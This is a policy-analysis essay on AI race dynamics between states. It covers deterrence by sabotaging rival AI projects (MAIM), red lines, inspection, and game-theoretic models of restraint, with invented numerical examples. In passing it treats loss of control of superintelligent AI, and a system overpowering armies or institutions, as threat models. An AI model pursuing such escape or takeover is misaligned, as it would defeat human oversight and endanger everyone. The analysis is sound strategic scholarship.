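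The problem of sequence applies more readily to AI, because it arises from one country being ahead of the other, not from any property of uranium. If the United States asked China to open its data centres before the United States accepted limits on its own most advanced systems, China would face the choice the Soviet Union faced at the second step. If China asked for an immediate halt with inspection to follow, the United States would face the risk in Gromyko's plan. Bessent's promise to write American values into the rules gives Beijing another reason to look for a hidden veto.

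The consultants' answer to seizure applies much less well to AI. It depended on a state needing a year to build a useful arsenal after taking a plant. A state that seized a shared data centre containing a finished model might be able to run the model almost at once, unless other members held something needed to run it. The consultants' answer also depended on a short lead being nearly worthless, and Baruch could assume that no nation would start a war with one bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe note that more nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a state is sure it can retaliate, but they see no obvious point at which further progress in AI would stop mattering. If they are right, even a one-month lead could make seizure worthwhile.

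## Deterrence without joint control: threats of sabotage

After the Baruch Plan failed, the nuclear powers fell back on threatening one another, and none has used a nuclear weapon against another. If threats could work as well for AI, an international authority would add little. The best-developed proposal for relying on threats is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), whose name recalls the "mutual assured destruction" (MAD) of the Cold War.

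### Why nuclear deterrence can hold

Deterrence needs a threat to retaliate if a rival attacks and an assurance not to if it holds back. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes credible threats and assurances as working together in the economist Thomas Schelling's classic formulation. With nuclear weapons the assurance is easy to give, because a government that launches no missiles gives its rival nothing to retaliate for.

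The threat of retaliation works because enough weapons would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker. Strategists call this a second-strike capability, and Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, treat it as central to why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war.

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in 1978 why some arms races are more dangerous than others. A state that arms for its own safety usually frightens its neighbours, who then arm too. The problem is mildest when defending is easier than attacking and when neighbours can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Jervis thought secure retaliatory forces had much the same effect as a strong defence, because they make attack pointless. For example, a state that hides its missiles in submarines protects itself without taking away its rival's ability to retaliate.

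Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features of nuclear stability. A nuclear launch is an unmistakable act, the victim can see it coming, and the victim knows who did it. The victim's weapons would survive the attack, and they would get through the attacker's defences. The weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides know all of this. The Cold War did not fully match this list, since there were false alarms and both sides sometimes sought the means to strike first. An arrangement that lacks one or two of the features could therefore still work.

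### The theory of mutual sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect that if one state races for superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks), its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. The state might use such a system to overpower everyone else, or it might lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, including its allies.

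Sabotage could start with covert interference in training runs. If that failed, the attacker could move on to open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI. Governments that expected this response would not make an open bid for dominance. For the theory to work, four things have to be true:

1. States can see when a rival's project becomes dangerous.
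2. They can disable it.
3. They are willing to do so despite the risk of retaliation.
4. Each government knows that the first three hold for its rivals.

Hendrycks and his co-authors predict this balance and recommend that states preserve it. Evidence that the threats would often fail counts against the prediction. To show that the recommendation is wrong, a critic also has to show that states would be safer doing something else.

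MAIM resembles MAD less than its name suggests. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, September 2025), a reply to critics, says that MAIM relies on pre-emption and compares it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Threats of pre-emption are in one respect more credible than threats of retaliation, because a government that sabotages a dangerous project may save itself, while one that has already lost its cities gains little by destroying someone else's. But the saboteur's own country is still intact when it attacks, so it has far more to lose if the victim hits back. The United States and China, unlike Iran, could respond with nuclear weapons.

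Michael Mazarr, a strategist at the American research organisation RAND, objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War. He argues that MAD was stable because neither side could profit from striking first, whereas MAIM relies on first strikes to keep order.

### When an attack pays

A simple condition shows what the argument is about. Let π be the chance that the rival reaches a decisive advantage if nobody interferes, and *V* the loss this would cause. Let *s* be the chance that sabotage would prevent it, and *C* the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. A state that waits expects to lose π*V*. A state that attacks expects to lose *C*, plus π(1 − *s*)*V* because the sabotage may fail. Attacking is better when

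π × *s* × *V* > *C*.

If *V* is 100, *s* is 0.6 and *C* is 20, an attack is worthwhile once π exceeds one third. In the next table, *V* stays at 100 and the other quantities vary. All the figures are invented.

| Situation | *s* | *C* | Attack pays when π exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.6 | 20 | 33% |
| More reliable sabotage | 0.9 | 20 | 22% |
| Data centres hardened against attack | 0.3 | 20 | 67% |
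| Victim expected to retaliate heavily | 0.6 | 45 | 75% |
| Hardened data centres and heavy retaliation | 0.3 | 45 | never |

Two governments can end up in a war that neither planned, even if each acts sensibly on its own estimate of π, because their estimates differ. Suppose American officials know that their project has serious technical problems and put π at 10%. They calculate that by attacking, China would avoid an expected loss of 6 units but incur a loss of 20, so they treat Chinese warnings as a bluff and carry on. Chinese officials see new data centres and tighter secrecy, and put π at 40%. They calculate that attacking would avoid an expected loss of 24 units, so they attack. The Americans regard this as unprovoked and retaliate.

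If both had put π at 10%, China would have had no reason to attack. If both had put it at 40%, the Americans would have taken the warning seriously and might have stopped. The danger arises when one side's estimate is above the threshold and the other's is below it. The Americans could not close the gap just by telling China that the project was in trouble, because they would have a motive to say so even if it were going well.

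The LessWrong forum post *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* makes the stronger claim that MAIM does not settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies that no player would gain by abandoning alone. The claim is too strong mathematically, because John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and moves has an equilibrium if the players may choose at random. But that equilibrium need not be peaceful. If states can race in secret, one may sometimes race and the other sometimes attack, and some of those attacks will hit a state that was holding back.

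Sabotage can also be reliable enough to justify an attack but not reliable enough to deter a rival from racing. Suppose π is 50%. Sabotage that works 60% of the time is then worthwhile, since the attacker expects to save 30 units and lose 20. But the rival's project still has a 20% chance of success. If the rival values dominance at 100 units, that chance is worth 20 units to it before subtracting the money and the damage, so it may well go ahead.

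RAND's Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr made a similar objection in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state that halted its own project would bear "essentially the same costs" as one whose project a rival destroyed. Sabotage is a weak punishment if it takes away only what the racer would have given up by complying. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful against a determined racer. The racer would have to divert money from research to protection, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it kept refusing inspection despite milder sabotage, everyone would know its intentions. These benefits would slow and expose a race rather than prevent one. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt, however, that any state facing the response they describe would keep racing regardless of the consequences.

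### Seeing the danger

The threat of sabotage needs a red line, an act that triggers the response. Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI development has nothing as distinct as a missile launch. A state could advance in steps too small for any one of them to seem worth a war. Work might also move to hidden or widely scattered sites. Even a rival that could watch the project might not be able to judge how dangerous the resulting system was.

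Hendrycks and Khoja answer that there is a usable red line, which they call an intelligence recursion, in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation of AI without human researchers. This is the most plausible way for a small lead to become an overwhelming one, because research would suddenly run at machine speed. They say most projections put superintelligence months to years after the recursion starts, long enough for rivals to react. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks it could take days or weeks.

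Even the slower estimate has problems. *Refining MAIM*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) essay that gives its author's own views, argues that the recursion is about the latest possible point to react. AI that writes software is only a short step from AI that does AI research, and outsiders may not notice when that step happens because the help AI gives researchers grows smoothly. A red line around the underlying abilities would not be much easier to police. A model built to be good at programming will probably also be good at AI research, and its developers can improve it considerably after training. The developers themselves find these improvements hard to predict, and a foreign government has to judge them through spies.

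Hendrycks and Khoja answer the charge of vagueness by arguing that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Governments can clarify the line through talks, and a small act of sabotage can serve as a warning if talks fail.

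The example fits retaliation better than pre-emption. The United States could decide after a cyberattack whether the damage had been bad enough, and it would still have its missiles. A state that wants to stop a recursion has to decide before the recursion succeeds. If it waits for clearer evidence, it may lose the chance to act, and if it acts sooner, it may attack a harmless project. Vague threats may make a racing state cautious, but they do not help the threatening state decide when to act.

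Inspection would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand it. The MIRI essay argues that this is circular, because a state needs inspection to know when to carry out the threat that is supposed to secure it. A state might avoid this problem by threatening other targets, such as other industries, or by using what its spies already know to demand a little more access. The essay mentions the first option and warns that states would resist such blackmail.

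AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes poor visibility the main objection to MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say that any race for superintelligence has this problem, with or without MAIM. This is their best general reply, and it is largely right, because states would fear each other's projects even without the doctrine. But a public doctrine could still make things worse by committing leaders to attack when they would otherwise have waited. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned that it could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", as Mazarr recalls in his later essay.

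Hendrycks and Khoja also concede that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement, although minimal forms need no treaty. Rivals would then share the power to inspect AI projects and perhaps to stop them. The strongest version of MAIM therefore involves a good deal of joint control, even though MAIM is an alternative to it.

### What sabotage can destroy

The claim that states can do some damage to AI projects is easier to believe. The most advanced systems need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, and Hendrycks and Khoja observe that the data centres housing it are too large and hot for companies to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

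It is less clear that sabotage would do enough damage to deter a rival. According to the MIRI essay, developers whose training run was corrupted could go back to the last good copy, though they might not notice the damage at once. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Chips in many places, of different makes and with different owners, would be even harder to destroy with one piece of software, and operators who spotted an attack could switch off the power. In the war games the essay's author had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed their progress but did not stop it. War games are weak evidence, because the organisers decide how well each kind of attack works, and the author grants that the sample is small.

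Missiles would do more damage, but Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, describes how they might be used. Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere would send out a pulse that damages electronics across a continent, and could set AI back by years. This would raise *s* close to 1, but it would also raise *C* enormously, since the pulse would take down much of the power grid along with the data centres.

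Delay is worth more to an attacker that is close behind its rival than to one that is far behind. Suppose each attack sets the rival back six months. A state that needs six months to catch up can attack once and be safe. A state that is two years behind would have to attack four times, and the rival would have rebuilt in better-protected places after the first. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only to hold off a dangerous race for some years until states agree on something more verifiable. Delay can achieve this if governments use the time to negotiate, but it fails if the rival uses the time to protect its facilities against further attacks.

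### Whether a state would dare

An attacker's risk depends mostly on how the victim would respond. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China would risk such a response if it sabotaged an American project, and its leaders might prefer the danger of American dominance to that of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the American policy to show that vague threats work, but it would also help to deter the sabotage on which their own scheme relies.

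The United States could deliberately make sabotage worse for the attacker. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which it threatens massive retaliation for any sabotage, protects its data centres and hides its progress. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without well-understood red lines. The strategy corresponds to the last row of the table, where attacking is never worthwhile. But that row applies only if the rival believes the threat, and secrecy would probably raise the rival's estimate of *V* or π.

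Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments would overcome their reluctance to sabotage rival AI projects. Intelligence services already spy on foreign technology and prepare to disrupt it, so the first steps require no change of policy. They compare bombing a data centre, which seems outrageous now, to mutual assured destruction, which would have seemed absurd in 1930. They also reject Rehman and his colleagues' description of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". In their view, the state that seeks total dominance is the aggressor, and the saboteur is defending itself. This argument might persuade the saboteur's allies, but it will not persuade a sabotaged state that thinks its project is harmless, and that state decides whether to retaliate.

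The two sides also disagree about attribution. Wildeford and Delaney consider it a weakness that nobody may be able to prove who carried out an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage stops a project whether or not the victim knows who did it. They are right, and a saboteur that expects to stay hidden faces a lower *C*. But anonymity makes the wider balance less safe. Delaney notes that Russia, which cannot compete in AI, may have more reason than China to sabotage an American project. Washington might then blame Beijing. A victim that didn't know who had attacked it, or why, also wouldn't know which of its activities to stop.

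Delaney estimates the probability of each step towards the outcome that MAIM predicts, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would set the American effort back by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance of that outcome.

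His figures also imply a 30% chance that China would not see the danger, a 28% chance that it would see it but not act effectively, and about a 17% chance that it would do serious damage and the United States would refuse to back down. On his numbers, if China does act, there is a 40% chance that the United States does not back down. He makes clear that these are guesses, but they show how the same threat can produce restraint or war.

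The fourth premise, that each government understands all this about the others, looks weakest at present. Mazarr reports that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. Most accounts of Chinese thinking suggest that experts there expect gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" sounds more like the belief that MAIM requires, but a slogan is weak evidence of what a government would risk a war for. If Beijing's estimate of π is low, it has little reason to attack, so Washington has little reason to fear an attack if it races. Hendrycks and Khoja expect both governments to take the danger more seriously as its implications become clear. That might happen quickly, and if one government did so well before the other, their estimates would differ in the way that leads to an unplanned war.

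### Resilience instead of sabotage

Some analysts would rather make attacks pointless than threaten them. Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, watch each other closely and keep investing so that neither fell far behind. They would also protect, disperse and duplicate their AI systems, and prepare wider society for attacks and accidents. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by RAND in April, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise recommend a more resilient AI industry, along with ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

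Mazarr's proposal depends on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, with years between a discovery and a usable weapon. If so, π stays low at any single moment and nobody has a good reason to attack. But if a recursion could turn a lead of months into dominance, as Hendrycks and Khoja think, a promise not to attack would be hard to keep. Mazarr accepts that leaders might come to believe in such a threshold even if it did not exist, and he wants the promises, intelligence and protection partly as insurance against this.

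Protection has a cost of its own while a state is still building it. Suppose China thinks it equally likely that an American project is harmless or certain to give a decisive advantage, and expects to find out within a year. With *V*, *s* and *C* as in the starting case, attacking now has an expected loss of 40. Waiting a year and attacking only if the project proves dangerous has an expected loss of 30, so China waits. Now suppose that the Americans are moving their chips into bunkers, which will cut *s* to 0.3 by next year. Waiting has an expected loss of 45, and China does better to attack at once. (The condition π*sV* > *C* misses this, because it treats the choice as now or never.)

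Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states to avoid hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr and Rideout could reply that the danger passes once the hardening is complete, and that exposed data centres tempt an enemy to attack in every crisis. Both points are sound. Hardening seems safest if states do it early, before anyone thinks a decisive advantage is close, or if rivals do it at a similar pace.

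Protecting nuclear forces may be a better way to reduce the fear. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could neutralise a large arsenal. Governments can keep their nuclear command systems off outside networks, and an attack with swarms of tiny drones, for example, might still leave dozens of warheads for retaliation. If a state is confident that enough of its warheads would survive, its rival's AI project offers no decisive advantage, so π falls and the state has less reason for sabotage. Protecting nuclear forces would not remove the danger that someone loses control of an AI system, or protect countries without nuclear weapons.

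### Thieves and terrorists

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect threats of sabotage to restrain everyone. They say that MAIM requires rational actors, and they describe rogue actors as "less predictable" than states. Their strategy therefore has a separate part on non-proliferation, meant to keep advanced chips and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists. The threat would also be hard to apply to terrorists. A group that stole a finished model could run it on far less hardware than training required, perhaps in rented data centres, and would have no conspicuous project to sabotage.

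MAIM may make it easier to steal model weights. For states to deter each other, their spies must be able to see into each other's projects and their hackers must be able to get in. Delaney notes that people who favour the scheme might therefore want laboratories to stop short of "cybersecurity level 5", the highest level on a scale for protecting AI systems, which is intended to keep out the most capable states. A somewhat lower level might still keep out ordinary criminals, but this would be risky because criminals can buy or steal the tools that states develop. A state that breaks in to look at the weights can also copy them. Inspectors with a right of entry could give rivals much of the same information without requiring anyone to leave the weights poorly protected.

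## When states would keep an agreement not to race

Under joint control, states would agree to stop trying to win the AI race if their rivals did the same. Supporters say this would remove the motive to race, but it would do so only if a state that trusted its rivals to hold back still preferred to hold back itself. Researchers who have modelled the race disagree about whether states would have this preference.

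### Two games

Most of the disagreement is about which of two standard games the race resembles. In both games, two players choose at the same time whether to hold back or to race. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player ranks the outcomes in this order, from best to worst:

1. It races alone.
2. Both hold back.
3. Both race.
4. It holds back alone.

Each player then does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. A promise to hold back does not help, because each player would gain by breaking it.

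In a stag hunt, which some authors call a trust dilemma, each player likes mutual restraint best, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each would most like to race while the other holds back. A player in a stag hunt races only if it expects the other to race. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, so the players need enough trust in each other to reach mutual restraint.

Some prisoner's dilemmas turn into the second game. The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) gives the example of overfishing, which is profitable in the short run but eventually leaves no fish to catch. Its author doubts that AI will follow this pattern, because a lead in AI does not diminish with use, the race might have only one round, and rivals cannot easily see each other's safety failures. He expects AI to remain a prisoner's dilemma unless racers come to doubt that they could control what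 they build.

### A worked example

The effect of that doubt is easy to calculate. Suppose that holding back together is worth 50 to each state, and that a state racing alone gains 100 if it wins. With probability *q*, however, its developers lose control of the AI, which costs it 200. Racing alone is then worth

100(1 − *q*) − 200*q* = 100 − 300*q*.

This is less than 50 once *q* exceeds one sixth. Above that level, a state that trusts its rival will hold back without inspectors or threats.

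To fill in the other outcomes, suppose that a rival's victory costs a state 100 and that loss of control costs every state 200, whoever caused it. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. (All these figures are invented.)

| Value to one state | *q* = 0 | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 100 | 70 | 10 |
| Both hold back | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Both race | 0 | −20 | −60 |
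| It holds back alone | −100 | −110 | −130 |
| Resulting game | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

Only the risk of losing control differs between the columns, so two governments that judge this risk differently can be playing different games.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. At that risk, racing alone is worth 55 in the example, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma by a small margin. They think the perceived danger is rising and cite open letters from scientists and polls of the public, but these are only indirect evidence of what the decision-makers believe. Trump's and Bessent's remarks about winning, quoted earlier, suggest a much lower *q* or a much larger prize. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which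 campaigns for a moratorium on superintelligence.

States might also care more about how they compare with rivals than about what they gain. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A country that slows down for safety then loses security whenever its rival carries on, which creates a prisoner's dilemma. This result is almost inevitable because the measure of security has no term for a disaster. The model describes a government that does not take loss of control seriously, and such governments may well exist.

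### The case that racing defeats itself

The best-known argument for the stag hunt starts from the beliefs of people who want the United States to race. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They also accept that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They then argue that on these assumptions racing is extremely dangerous even for the leader, for three reasons:

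- Rivals would have a reason to attack the project first, as the previous section described.
- Losing control would be a catastrophe, because the system could by assumption overpower any army. It would also be more likely, because only very fast progress could give such an advantage, and fast progress leaves little time to develop methods of control.
- The few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions as easily as a foreign state.

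States that understood this would prefer mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this by valuing mutual restraint at 10 for each state, racing alone at 2, a mutual race at 1 and holding back alone at 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rank the outcomes in the same order in *Against racing to AGI* (2025).

Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification does not have to be perfect, because a state needs only enough confidence that the other is holding back. It needs less confidence as mutual restraint becomes more attractive compared with a race. Both points are correct, but how much confidence is enough depends heavily on the numbers assumed. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a state should hold back if it is more than 11% sure that its rival is doing the same. In the worked example, it would need to be 33% sure at *q* = 0.5, 64% sure at *q* = 0.3 and 89% sure at *q* = 0.2. States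 that are only slightly afraid of losing control therefore need almost complete trust, even in a stag hunt.

They also give an example of a state that would race despite the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government concerned only with its own survival would go ahead. An agreement would change that decision only if it convinced the government that the chance of China building superintelligence was below 10%.

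The third danger is the least convincing deterrent. A system that lets a few people overpower their own country threatens its citizens, but a ruler who expects to be one of those people may see it as a benefit. The argument depends on the state being a single actor that fears for its constitution, and some governments would not have that fear.

### RAND's model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), derives both games from one formula. Two equal countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to build AGI first and receives *A*, while the other receives *B*. If either country accelerates, both also lose *c*, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse and conflict between great powers.

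At equal pace, each country has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. By accelerating alone, a country therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and pays *c*. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

and otherwise a coordination game with the stag hunt's two stable outcomes. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2, the gain is 24. A shared cost of 15 gives a prisoner's dilemma, and a shared cost of 30 gives a coordination game.

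Two assumptions limit how far the model applies to joint control. It assumes that somebody always builds AGI, so cooperation means building it carefully, which is closer to an inspectorate than to a ban. It also assumes that the loser still benefits, since *B* is positive, so the contest is milder than one for a decisive advantage. If coming second were worth −100, the gain from accelerating would rise to 60, and restraint would be stable only if the shared loss exceeded 60.

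Abraham and colleagues also study a version with many rounds, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round and the countries meanwhile earn income from ordinary AI. If they fix their pace at the start, restraint is stable when

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*.

Here *p* is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, *C* is the income per round when both countries are careful, and *F* is the income of a country that accelerates alone. With the same numbers and a shared cost of 15, careful development has to earn 1 more than accelerating if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and 9 more if the chance is 50%.

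Countries can do better if they respond to any cheating by accelerating permanently. Restraint then holds as long as AGI is far enough away and mutual restraint earns more in the meantime than a mutual race. But this threat weakens as AGI approaches, because countries have less future income to lose. Abraham and colleagues assume that the chance of AGI arriving stays constant over time, but acknowledge that it may change in practice. If it rises, an agreement could work for years and then fail when breaking it is most dangerous.

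### How often inspectors would have to catch a cheat

Inspection might make restraint stable where it would not be otherwise. Let *d* be the probability that the other parties discover cheating in time to stop it, and suppose a state they stop gets 0. Cheating is then worth (1 − *d*)(100 − 300*q*), which must be less than 50 for restraint to be stable.

| What the state's leader believes | Value of cheating undetected | Detection needed |
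|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of losing control | 10 | None |
| 10% chance | 70 | Above 2/7, or about 29% |
| No chance | 100 | Above 50% |
| No chance, and victory is worth 1,000 | 1,000 | Above 95% |

How much detection an agreement needs depends more on the leaders than on the technology. An inspectorate that catches 40% of cheats is more than enough to deter a leader who sees a 10% risk, but it does not restrain one who sees no risk. The cautious leader then has reason to race too, because racing is the better choice for a state that expects its rival to cheat. An agreement must therefore be designed for its most confident or ambitious member rather than the average one.

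Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, assumes, rather than measures, that an AI audit catches a cheat 80% of the time. If every cheat faced one audit in time, *d* would be 80%, and the first three leaders in the table would comply but the fourth would not. If auditors reached only half of the cheats in time, *d* would fall to 40%. If every cheat faced two independent audits in time, *d* would rise to 96%, just enough for the fourth leader to comply, but a site hidden well enough to escape the first audit would probably escape the second.

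The fourth leader is harder to restrain than the table suggests. An open race with even odds is worth 450 to him, far more than the 50 from mutual restraint. If the other parties responded to his cheating only by racing too, he would still be better off than under the agreement, so even perfect detection would not stop him. The other parties would need some way to halt his project. The prospect of a renewed race can deter leaders with less extreme aims.

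The table also assumes that an undetected cheat always wins. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on chips that could enforce agreed rules, compares agreements by how much cheating would raise the cheat's chance of winning. This test is useful because it partly answers the critics' claim that cheating is more rewarding when others show restraint. If the honest parties could resume work quickly, a cheat might get only a short head start. In the worked example, even a leader who sees no risk gains nothing by cheating if it gives him less than a 75% chance of winning. For the leader who values victory at 1,000, that threshold falls to about 14%.

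It is not obvious in advance which state will be hardest to keep in an agreement. Roussel and colleagues allow one state to be ahead, and find a situation they call "Subversion", in which the leader pauses because it expects to win anyway and fears a disaster. The state behind fears a disaster less and treats the pause as its chance to overtake. When the two are nearly level, both usually race unless they greatly fear losing control. An agreement might therefore have to satisfy the leader at one time and the trailing state at another.

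### More teams and more information

A joint laboratory would reduce the number of competitors, which *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found usually lowers the risk of disaster. Inspectors would also tell the competitors more about each other, which the paper found can raise that risk.

In their model, each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins the race, and the probability that its AI is safe equals its safety level. A high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners. The teams' enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, when they do not mind who wins, to 1, when they consider a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

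The three compare teams that know nobody's skill, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. When nobody knows anything, for example, the chance of disaster with *n* teams is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *e* is 0.5:

| What teams know | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
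|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that knows it has a close rival cuts its safety precautions to stay ahead. Adding teams generally makes this worse, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five teams.

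The finding that more teams increase the risk supports merging projects, which Armstrong and colleagues recommend. Joint projects could also reduce enmity, which lowers the risk regardless of what the teams know about each other. The model also finds that such knowledge can increase the risk, which is a concern for inspection because inspectors might reveal that two states were nearly level. However, the teams in the model cannot make agreements, so it leaves out how information could help states keep one. In the worked example, restraint is worthwhile because states can learn about cheating.

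The two findings are compatible if inspectors report whether a state has kept within the limits and reveal as little as possible about how good its systems are. That would be difficult, because evidence that a state has kept within a limit on compute also shows roughly how much compute it has.

### Racing in spite of the danger

Some analysts think fear of disaster will not restrain states. *The Nuclear Fallacy* (2026), an essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian foreign-policy institute, claims that Washington and Beijing are already in a "suicide region", where both know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid that the other will get it first. A company would not sell a product with a 50% chance of exploding, but according to the essay, a state would race at such odds because everyone shares the risk of extinction while only the winner gets the prize.

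Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives the mathematics behind this idea. Tan compares being first to deploy AGI with being second, in a race where one of the two will deploy it. In the worked example at *q* = 0.5, being first is worth −50 and being second is worth −150, so both outcomes are bad but being first is better by 100. If the loss from a disaster were 2,000 instead of 200, the values would be −950 and −1,050, and the gap would still be 100. The loss cancels out because a state suffers it whether it is first or second.

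Fear of disaster can even make a state race harder. If a government thinks its own project has a 10% chance of going wrong and its rival's has a 50% chance, being first is worth 70 and being second −150. The worse it expects a disaster to be, the more it wants to be in charge. Tan calls this the "Saviour's Trap", and quotes the heads of several AI companies giving similar reasons for building the technology themselves.

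The main reply is that the comparison leaves out a third outcome, in which neither state deploys. At *q* = 0.5, mutual restraint is worth 50 and racing alone is worth −50, so a state that trusts its rival does better to wait. The cost *c* cancels out in RAND's model too. Once one country accelerates, both pay *c* whatever the other does, so the other should accelerate too, however large *c* is. But a large *c* also makes mutual restraint stable. Tan accepts the distinction, saying that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, while he describes the decision to deploy once it is under way.

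The objection therefore shows that awareness of the danger would not by itself stop a race that both sides think is certain to continue, but it doesn't show that they would break an agreement they could verify. In Tan's account of nuclear deterrence, a state that waits survives. Joint control of AI would have to assure states that they, too, would survive if they waited.

Tan thinks verification could partly achieve this. If monitoring showed that a rival was years away from AGI, the leader could take its time over safety. But if it showed that the rival was close, the state behind might rush out an unsafe system before it lost. He therefore recommends combining verification with an agreement to share the benefits. If the winner in the worked example had to give half of its 100 to the other state, racing alone would be worth 50(1 − *q*) − 200*q*, or 50 − 250*q*, which is never more than the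 50 from holding back.

It is hard to see who would enforce a promise that the winner will share the proceeds. A state with a decisive advantage could keep everything, and its rivals know this. Sharing the power to use the system from the beginning, as in a joint laboratory, would be more dependable, provided that the host could not seize the laboratory.

### What the models leave out

All these models treat a state as a single decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct their companies' choices, and say later work should include private firms. Firms may want to race when their governments do not. Suppose a company would earn 10 under an agreement and 100 by winning, and could lose only the 20 its shareholders invested. If it counts only its own money, it prefers to race until the chance of disaster reaches 75%. Its government, which would bear the rest of the damage,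 would prefer to stop at about 17%. A government that signs an agreement therefore also has to enforce it against its own industry, which may be its main source of advice on how dangerous the technology is.

Domestic politics could favour either restraint or racing. RAND's study mentions that accidents might cause a public backlash that slowed a racing country. But voters might punish a president who seemed to be letting China win, and a legislature might refuse to approve an agreement that the president considered safe. The payoffs in the models would then change with the news and elections.

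Changes of leader are probably the most serious omission, because they affect how strict an agreement has to be. Suppose each of two states has a 5% chance every year of gaining a leader who values victory at 1,000. The chance that at least one of them does so within ten years is about 64%. Inspection that catches 60% of cheats would satisfy both present governments, even if neither believed it could lose control, but within that time a leader whom it could not restrain would probably come to power. A government that expected its rival to gain such a leader would have some reason to prepare in secret while the agreement was still working.

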